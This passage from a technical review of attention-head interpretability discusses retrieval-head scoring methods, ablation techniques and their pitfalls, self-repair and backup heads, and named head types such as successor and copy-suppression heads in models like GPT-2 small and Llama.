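The constant $t$ sets how sharply the score responds to differences in attention between documents. Suppose $t = 0.1$ and there is one wrong document. A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the right document and 0.5 to the wrong one scores 0.12, while a second head that gives them 0.2 and 0.05 scores 0.82. The QRHead score would rank the first head higher.

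This difference matters most when the wrong passages closely resemble the right one. On a dataset of duplicate questions from Quora, the first-stage search scored 86.7. Re-ranking lowered this to 74.6 with eight QRHeads from Llama 3.1 8B and to 82.3 with eight contrastive heads. The gap was much smaller across all 15 datasets, where the QRHeads averaged 51.3 and the contrastive heads 52.1. Eight literal-copying heads averaged 50.0, slightly less than using every head.

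Combining the comparisons by Tran and colleagues with those by Zhang and colleagues shows how far the lists for Llama 3.1 8B overlap:

| Lists compared | Shared in top 8 | Shared in top 32 | Shared in top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying and QRHead | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Literal copying and contrastive | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| QRHead and contrastive | 3 | 27 | 53 |
| Average for two random lists | 0.06 | 1 | 4 |

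The top 64 heads found by each test overlap far more than expected by chance, but the tests rank different heads as strongest within that group. This matters for re-ranking, which uses only a few heads. Tran and colleagues got the best results on one dataset with the top four contrastive heads in Llama and the top nine in Mistral, and adding more heads often made the ranking worse.

Each test gives similar results when researchers repeat it with different questions or texts, so random variation in the questions does not explain why the tests disagree. Zhang and colleagues used three separate samples of 128 questions, and any two of the resulting lists for Llama shared at least 51 of their top 64 heads. When Tran and colleagues replaced general-knowledge questions with ones on biomedicine, finance or fact-checking, at least six of the eight contrastive heads stayed the same. The question-based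 scores that Ma and colleagues used in *HeadMem* correlated with the attention that heads gave to the answer in new texts, at 0.98 in Llama, 0.80 in Mistral and 0.75 in Qwen2.5.

### What a head writes

All the scores based on attention leave out the OV circuit. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, include it in a score called LOCOS. In their example, the model has to answer "Yuki" using a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. Head A puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower", but its output barely changes the logit of "Yuki", while head B puts only 0.08 there and raises that logit by 1.3. A test based on attention would choose head A, although head B contributes much more to the answer.

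LOCOS multiplies the attention weight by the effect of what the head writes. Suppose that the model is at position $i$ and about to write the answer token $y$. Let $u_y$ be the row of the model's final matrix that produces the logit of $y$. The contribution from an earlier position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y \cdot (W_O W_V x_j)$$

For a needle of $n$ tokens in a text of $T$ tokens, the score at that step is

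$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{T-n} \sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The fraction adjusts for length. In a made-up example from the paper, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the rest of the text contributes 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. If a head favours "Yuki" equally wherever it attends, the subtraction cancels its contribution. The final score is an average over all the answer tokens the model got right.

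Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a needle test whose answers depend on the needle's meaning. Literal copying is a poor guide to the heads involved: the best head's retrieval score was 0.97 on the ordinary needle test and 0.03 on NoLiMa. To disable a head, they replaced its query with its average query. The head could then no longer choose positions by their relevance to the question, although it still wrote something. They measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on 800 new questions. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401, and disabling 50 of its 1,152 heads had these effects:

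| Basis for choosing the 50 heads | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Literal copying on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Literal copying on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. In four of the other five models, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero, and in Qwen3-32B it fell to 0.077.

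The attention-only version in the third row uses the same subtraction as LOCOS but leaves out what the head writes. In Qwen3-8B, it achieves more than half of LOCOS's improvement over literal copying on the same questions. The two versions did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version was better at finding important heads once the list was long enough. Disabling its top 20 heads reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 LOCOS heads.

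LOCOS treats each head's output as if it went straight to the final logits, so its scores can be wrong for heads whose output is transformed by later layers. That might explain the result in Gemma, but the evidence is mixed. Adding a learned correction for the later layers closed much of the gap for long lists of heads but worsened the choice of the very top heads.

### Is the LOCOS result circular?

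LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so disabling them should lower that logit even if the heads retrieve nothing. That would make the ablation result circular. Gema and colleagues tested this by disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores. They argue that these heads also support the answer strongly, but mainly from positions outside the needle. Disabling these heads barely changed the NoLiMa score.

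This control is inconclusive because, as the paper's derivation shows, a head also gets a negative score if it attends to the needle and lowers the answer's logit. Removing such a head should help the model, so a group that includes some of them is not a fair comparison. A stricter control would use only heads that strongly raise the right answer's logit by attending to tokens outside the needle.

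Tests on other tasks provide better evidence. Disabling the LOCOS heads left the models' performance near normal on matching cities to countries, answering questions about well-known facts, and adding or subtracting two numbers, so the models don't need these heads for every task. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 also lowered accuracy on two tasks that Gema and colleagues had not used to choose the heads. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model must track objects through a story.

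The LOCOS heads' advantage over the literal-copying heads was less consistent on these two tasks. Across six models, disabling the LOCOS heads lowered scores the most in 6 of 12 comparisons. On MuSiQue, disabling the literal-copying heads lowered scores more in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1. Disabling the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, so these heads are not limited to retrieval by meaning.

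Gema and colleagues also compared LOCOS with activation patching, which copies one head's activity at a time from a run with the needle intact into a run with the needle removed or scrambled. The two methods shared only 2 of their top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 of 10 in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers conclude that the LOCOS heads matter as a group, but that the list does not identify individually essential heads.

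The tests may disagree partly because they pick out heads used at different stages of retrieval. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the top contrastive heads are in layers 8 to 14, and Tran and colleagues could remove the last half of the layers with almost no loss in re-ranking quality. The top LOCOS heads in the Qwen3 models are in the last quarter of the layers. Models may use the earlier heads to locate the relevant passage and the later ones to produce the answer. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and LOCOS tends to favour heads close to the output.

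### Heads that retrieve at one step but not the next

Each of these lists averages a head's behaviour over many questions. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead recorded which heads were copying at each step, using the two conditions of the original retrieval score. Their needle was a random string, described as "the magic word".

In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. The Jaccard similarity between the active heads at one step and those at the next was 0.28, so fewer than half of the active heads were still active a token later. The similarity between the active heads and a fixed list of the 20 best was 0.35. In Qwen3-8B, about 20 heads copied at each step, and 415 of the 1,152 heads copied at least once.

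To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues generated each token twice. At each step, they ran the model normally, noted which heads were copying, and discarded the token. They then disabled those heads and generated the token again. With these heads disabled, the model failed the needle test at almost every text length and needle position. Disabling random heads, or the same average number of heads from the fixed list, did much less damage.

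Lin and colleagues conclude that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable, but their method is biased towards a large effect. It disables all the heads it detects copying at that step. Disabling a fixed list of the same size removes some heads that are idle at that step and leaves some active ones working. The experiment therefore compares removing all of the detected copying with removing part of it, and the first should do more damage even if the heads are interchangeable.

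A second experiment disabled more and more of the active heads. Other heads began to copy, including several from the fixed top 20, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were disabled. The replacements did not make up for the disabled heads, but the scoring exaggerates the failure because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time would get a full 25-token answer right only 28% of the time.

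Lin and colleagues also found that a model's final internal state at one step has a correlation of 0.93 with the copying pattern at the next step, which they interpret as a sign of planning. A simpler explanation is that the model is partway through copying a continuous string, so its current state contains a lot of information about the next few tokens.

### Choosing heads during retrieval-augmented generation

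Lin and colleagues made a fairer comparison using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant passages and supplies them to the model as it writes. They hid the source text from the model until a detector flagged a likely error in its draft. Five heads then determined which parts of the text to reveal, and the model rewrote the sentence. The five were either the most active heads, as predicted by a small trained network from the model's internal state, or a fixed set.

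On questions that require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.559 with predicted heads and 0.510 with the fixed list. In three other models, predicted heads had an advantage of less than 0.02. In Llama 3.2 3B, the fixed list did better, with 0.539 against 0.499 for predicted heads.

The advantage in Llama 3.1 8B also depended on using only five heads. With ten, neither the predicted heads (0.388) nor the fixed list (0.377) scored clearly better than heads chosen at random each time (0.381).

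### What a fixed list can describe

A fixed list of 100 heads covers most of the active heads, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does not. They cite the Jaccard similarity in Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 0.35 to 0.12 when they extended the list from 20 heads to 100. But if 13 heads are active, the similarity for a list of 100 cannot exceed 13/100, or 0.13, even when the list includes every active head. A similarity of 0.12 means that about 12 of the 13 were on the list. The same calculation for the other four models puts at least 90% of the active heads in the top 100.

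A fixed list can therefore identify the heads that are likely to copy, if it is long enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads on a list of 100 do nearly all the copying on this test, while a list of 20 misses about a third of the heads active at a typical step. No fixed list shows which heads are working at a given moment. *PeekKV* (2026) reports a similar shift on a larger scale, where the heads most active while a model reads a prompt differ from those most active while it writes the answer.

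The right list of heads also depends on its purpose. Contrastive scores are better for ranking similar passages, and LOCOS is usually better for finding the heads an answer depends on when the model cannot copy that answer. For choosing which stored keys and values to compress, Gema and colleagues recommend combining several tests, because LOCOS alone could miss heads in the middle layers that other tests find.

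## When does disabling a head show what it does?

Disabling a head can show that a model's behaviour depends on it, but this alone rarely shows what the head computes. The damage may be general, or it may come from the value that replaced the head's output. Later components may also compensate and hide the damage. The evidence that researchers offer about heads comes in four strengths, from weakest to strongest:

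| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An attention pattern | Where the head gets information | Whether the model uses that information |
| A drop in performance after ablation | The model depends on the head | Whether removing the head harms other tasks as much |
| A drop specific to one task | The head matters more for this task than for others | Which step of the task it performs |
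| A tested account of what the head reads and writes | The head's function on the inputs tested | Its function on other inputs |

### Attention as an explanation

Researchers have argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models that add a single attention layer to a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word. For one negative film review, a model's attention weights pointed to the word "waste" as the reason for its prediction. Jain and Wallace found very different weights that pointed to the word "was" but gave essentially the same prediction.

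*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, with the rest of the network fixed, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only one. When they trained whole models to make similar predictions from different weights, the new weights were less informative than the ordinary ones on three of four datasets. On film reviews, a simple classifier scored 0.905 when guided by the ordinary weights and 0.700 when guided by the alternatives.

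Neither side showed that a large attention weight is enough to establish a cause, and later work on transformers suggests that it isn't. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 59 models with heads whose attention picked out a sentence's main auxiliary verb. Replacing these heads' attention with an average pattern or equal weights had almost no average effect on how the models handled unfamiliar sentences, and accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. Conversely, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), describes an influential head that looked unremarkable on six measures of attention and output and was revealed only by ablation.

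### An audit of ablation in GPT-2

Ablating a head directly tests whether a model's behavior depends on it, provided that the code removes the intended head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and found that it did not remove single heads.

To remove one head, the program should set that head's part of the layer's joined vector to zero before the output matrix mixes the heads together. Instead, it set numbers to zero after the mixing, when each number already combined contributions from every head. Suppose head A adds (3, 1) to the stream and head B adds (−1, 2), so the layer adds (2, 3). Removing head A should leave (−1, 2). Setting the first number of the total to zero gives (0, 3), which keeps the 1 from head A and loses the −1 from head B.

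Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model saw four random words and then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the faulty method had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct method. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same was true in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, where the correlation was 0.001.

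The choice of performance measure can also hide the effect of disabling a head. GPT-2 small had an accuracy of 99.5% on the copying task and 0% on a set of addition problems. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and near 100% a model can become much less confident without changing its answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 nats on the copying task. This corresponds to a probability of about 44%.

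Using the correct method, Huang chose the five heads whose individual removal did the most harm on 100 examples, then tested them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, enough to reduce a probability of 44% to about 29%. The average was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers as the chosen five. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen five.

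Removing these heads clearly hurt performance on the copying task, but the effect may not be specific to copying. It also worsened performance on the addition problems by about 0.27 nats, only 0.139 nats less than on copying. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274) in a rerun with 500 examples per task. For the five heads chosen in DistilGPT2, the difference was significant (0.492 nats, p = 0.001).

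Addition is a poor control task here because GPT-2 small cannot do it. A lower log-probability on these problems shows that the ablation disrupted something, but not an ability to add. A task that the model does well without copying would give a clearer comparison.

Huang's five heads are also not the ones that researchers usually identify as GPT-2 small's induction heads. Huang's heads are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0 (layer first, counting from zero). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had found that heads 5.5 and 6.9 match prefixes and copy on repeated random tokens. Huang's three heads in layer 0 cannot be induction heads of the usual kind, which depend on a head in an earlier layer.

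A head can therefore be important for a task without performing the task's characteristic step. Heads in the first layer may matter because much of the later computation uses their output. But an induction head may seem unimportant because other heads do the same job, as may have happened in Saldaña Ulloa's tests of the GPT-2 family.

### What should replace the head's output?

Huang set each head's output to zero, which the rest of the model may never have encountered in training. To see what this removes, one can split the output of a head on a text $x$ into its average over many texts and a part that varies, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

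$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero-ablation removes both the head's mean output and $\delta(x)$, its deviation from that mean on text $x$, while mean-ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Patching replaces $\delta(x)$ with the head's deviation on another text. Researchers often call this resample ablation when they use an unrelated text only to disable the head.

The difference between zeroing a head and mean-ablating it, which replaces its output with the average, matters if later layers rely on that average. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing this head could badly damage the model, even though its output contains no information about the text, while mean-ablating it would change nothing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific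 Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that cutting a model down to the components needed for one task required keeping more of them when the rest were zeroed than when they were mean-ablated.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean-ablation deletes information that varies across the texts used to compute the average and preserves whatever those texts share. For instance, Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name always occurs twice. An average over such sentences would still pass later layers the information that a name was repeated, so the researchers averaged over similar sentences with three different names.

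Mean-ablation and patching can also put a model into unfamiliar states. The average of a head's outputs for "Mary" and "John" may be a vector that the head never produces for any name. Patching uses an output that the head did produce, but combines it with the rest of the stream from a different text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that such combinations may be impossible on any input. Setting a head's output to zero changes its activity by a different amount than setting it to the average, so *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the change as a dose and measures how the effect varies with its size.

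### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues went further than ablation and traced what groups of heads read and write. They studied how GPT-2 small predicts who receives something in a sentence. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56. To do this task, it would be enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

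The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with different names, but only along the direct route to one destination, such as the logits or another head's queries. They kept the other heads' outputs at their original values. If the result changes a lot, the head affects that destination without going through another head.

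The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Where they attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is repeated, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | The same signal, by a different route |
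| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Varies | Mostly help to produce "Mary" when the name movers are disabled |

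The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here "John". To find out what these heads pass on, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from sentences that differed in specific ways. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99 when the patched outputs indicated the position of the wrong name, so the model preferred "John". It fell only to 2.45 when they indicated the right position but came from a sentence with unrelated names, but to −3.16 when both position and name were reversed. The heads therefore convey both where the repeated name is and which name it is. An ordinary ablation could not have separated these two effects or shown that position has the larger one.

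Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole by mean-ablating everything outside it except the feed-forward blocks. The circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. If the model relies on detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

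The circuit is still incomplete. If it contained every relevant part, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. The effects were similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst cases found sets where the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads contributed most directly to the right answer. Other heads had changed their contributions. Four of the eight backup heads resembled name movers in how they attended and wrote. The other four were more varied, and one of them tended to write in favour of the wrong name.

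The backups are hard to find by ablating heads one at a time in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different rankings separated the eight backups from GPT-2 small's other heads, excluding the name movers. It measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the name movers were ablated gave 0.94.

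Some of the compensation came from the two negative name movers, which did not take over the name movers' job. These heads normally lower the logit of "Mary", and they lower it less when the name movers no longer promote that name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to them. For example, if one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3, although nothing has replaced it.

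### Measuring self-repair

Researchers call these later changes self-repair. To measure it, they compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

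In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much later components compensate for a disabled layer in a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They disabled whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some later attention layers contributed more, and some late feed-forward blocks suppressed the likely answer less.

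Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it. Dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda disabled single heads in models from several families and found self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

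Part of this self-repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the model divides what remains by a smaller number, which makes every other contribution larger. Write $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation. With all other components unchanged,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

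Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and disabling the head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% difference in scaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they regard the figure as a rough guide.

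The choice of ablation affects this rescaling. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the divisor shrank on 91% after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

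They also say that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, although their evidence is anecdotal. Retrieval heads may be different. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As the surviving retrieval heads contributed less, backup heads contributed more and copy-suppressing heads suppressed less. By the tenth removal, there was almost no suppression left to reduce. The first few removals may therefore understate how much the model depends on these heads.

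Disabling a head can also have little effect because other heads do the same job, even if later components do not compensate for the loss. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that read both images and text, and disabled 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B that promoted stored knowledge over what the image showed. In 85.5% of the cases where disabling the whole group changed the answer, disabling any one head alone did not change it. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Disabling single heads still weakened the model's preference for the stored answer, so measuring the strength of that preference revealed partial contributions that were not visible in the final answers.

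### Learning a gate for every head

If two heads can replace each other, removing either one alone makes it look dispensable. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) address this in *Causal Head Gating* by testing all heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open) before the output matrix mixes the heads' outputs. They keep the model's weights fixed and train the gates to make the model predict the correct text for a task as well as possible.

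An open gate does not yet show that a head is useful, because training has no reason to close the gate on a head that makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore start from gates trained without any preference and continue the training twice. One run slightly favours open gates and the other slightly favours closed ones:

| Role of the head | Gate when training favours open | Gate when training favours closed | Expected effect of removal |
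|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Near 1 | Near 1 | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Near 0 | Near 0 | Performance improves |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 | Little change |

If two heads are interchangeable, the run that favours closed gates can close one but not both. Which one stays open may depend on chance, so repeating the procedure can reveal the redundancy. Nam and colleagues ran it ten times for each combination of four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of heads facilitated a grammar task in at least one run, but only 1.4% did so in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Many different sets of heads can therefore support the same performance, and a head's role depends on which others are active.

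A variant trains the gates to preserve one ability while removing another. Nam and colleagues trained gates on five simple word tasks to keep the model's ability to learn from examples and remove its ability to follow instructions. When they tested the gates on a sixth task, turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. When they instead trained the gates to keep instruction following and remove learning from examples, accuracy with examples fell to 0% as intended, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%.

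The method shows which heads matter together but not what they compute. Closing a gate also zero-ablates the head, which has the drawbacks described above. Because training adjusts all the gates together, it may find a combination of heads that performs the task well but in a different way from the intact model.

### Controls for an ablation study

Few ablation studies use every control that these problems call for. A sound one would:

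1. **Test the code.** Huang's tests check that the intervention changes only the chosen head's part of the joined vector, and that undoing it restores the original output exactly.
2. **Use a measure with room to move.** Log-probability or logit difference can reveal changes that accuracy hides. Researchers should also report how well the intact model performs.
3. **Choose and test heads on different examples.** Otherwise, some of the chosen heads may rank highly by luck.
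4. **Compare with random heads from the same layers.** Early layers may be more sensitive to any removal, so heads drawn from the whole model can be too easy a comparison.
5. **Test other tasks that the model can do.** This separates a specific effect from general damage. Where two types of head overlap, the comparison should exclude the shared heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did. A method that selects heads for supporting the answer, such as LOCOS, also needs a comparison with heads that support it without retrieving.
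6. **Try more than one replacement value.** If zero-ablation does harm and mean-ablation does not, the model may need only the head's average output. The study should say which texts supplied the average.
7. **Remove heads in groups as well as singly.** Measuring the remaining heads again after each removal can expose backups and released suppression.
8. **Patch in specific information.** To claim that a head carries a name or a position, researchers should change only that and predict how the output will move. The prediction should also hold for new kinds of input, as it did when Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary".

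## Does each head have one job that can be named?

Most heads probably do not have one job that can be named. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found only 14 that seemed to have a single role. The rest appeared to be polysemantic, meaning they perform several unrelated functions. Anthropic's HeadVis study describes four selected heads in detail from a much larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Four selected heads are not enough to estimate what share of the model's heads have a single role, but the study shows several ways a head's label can be wrong or too narrow.

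Like induction heads and retrieval heads, successor heads and copy-suppression heads have well-documented functions. These last two labels differ in how much of a head's behaviour they describe.

### Successor heads

A successor head turns an item in an ordered list into the next one, for example "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

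The increment happens in the head's OV circuit. To test a head, Gould and colleagues took the initial vector $e_t$ of a token $t$ and passed it through the model's first feed-forward block, the head's OV circuit and the final matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, W_O W_V\, \text{MLP}_0(e_t)$$

A head counts as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens in eight lists, it gives the next item a higher logit than any other item in the same list. For "Monday", for example, "Tuesday" must get a higher logit than any other day. The lists include numbers up to 200, number words, days, months and letters.

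This test is fairly lenient. "Tuesday" has to score higher than only the other days, not the whole vocabulary. Numbers up to 200 make up about two thirds of the basic lists, so a head could pass by incrementing numbers alone. The calculation also skips the QK circuit, so it does not show when the head attends to a list item in real text.

In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found that the vectors for "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve" share a feature for positions in an ordered list that end in 2. They trained a simple classifier to identify this last digit from the vectors for numbers, and it also identified the digit correctly for 94 of 102 tokens from the other lists. A shared code for position would let one head increment days, months and numbers without a separate rule for each.

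Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small (layer first, as before) is a clear example. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that the head's successor score on the numbers from 1 to 97 is 87%, compared with an average of about 3% for all heads. The same head scores 59% on a test of copying.

Successor heads do more than increment, and Gould and colleagues describe them as polysemantic. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, say that these heads also complete acronyms, copy, and favour larger numbers.

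### Copy-suppression heads

A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a token that the model is about to repeat. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love". Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

*Copy Suppression* traces both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights:

- **QK circuit:** If the query represents a prediction of some token, the highest-scoring key is the one for that same token. This holds for 95.7% of the vocabulary.
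- **OV circuit:** If the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. This holds for 84.7% of the vocabulary.

The researchers then measured how much of the head's behaviour the mechanism covers. In one run they mean-ablated the head's direct effect on the logits. In another they removed everything except copy suppression. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of it that lowered the attended token's logit. Let $D_{\text{all}}$ and $D_{\text{rest}}$ be the average changes in the model's predictions in the two runs, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The share explained is

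$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{rest}}}{D_{\text{all}}} = 76.9\%$$

The average covers a large sample of web text, so this is much stronger evidence for a single main job than success on one task. The account still leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained and doesn't predict how strongly the head will suppress a given token.

Head 10.7 had earlier been labeled a "negative name mover". In the sentences about Mary and John, it seemed to work against the right answer for no clear reason. On ordinary text, its effect is not specific to names and is usually helpful, because repeating a recent word is often a mistake. The first label was accurate for the task but described only one instance of a more general function.

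### All 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues surveyed a whole model using sparse autoencoders, a method that does not start from a known task. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers trained one for each layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, joined end to end. They sampled features from every layer and could interpret about 80% of them.

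Each feature is a direction in this joined vector, so it can be cut into 12 slices, one for each head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, that head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For example, if one slice has length 6 and the others add up to 2, the head's share is 0.75. For each head, an annotator looked at the ten features with the highest shares, along with texts that activated them, and judged whether they belonged together:

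| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Several unrelated groups | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues warn that ten features are few, and that the ranking may leave out a head's less prominent roles. Ten related features are therefore only weak evidence that a head has one job, and the true number of single-role heads could be below 14. Unrelated features are still good evidence that a head has several jobs.

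It could also be higher if a job is defined more broadly. The ten features of head 5.10 all respond to the subject of the text and favour words that suit it. The annotator counted this head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say one could also call it a general "context" head.

Kissane and colleagues checked one polysemantic head without using the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. On both tasks, ablating this head increased the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. They also cite a 2023 case in which one head in a four-layer model without feed-forward blocks acted as an induction head in some places and as a previous-token head in others.

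The survey also found differences between heads with the same label. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, and their features suggested that 5.1 needs a longer match. On repeated random tokens, the induction score of 5.1 rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once at least two tokens matched, while 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token.

The researchers then took real texts with long matches and changed a token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. Some of the apparent redundancy among induction heads may therefore be specialisation.

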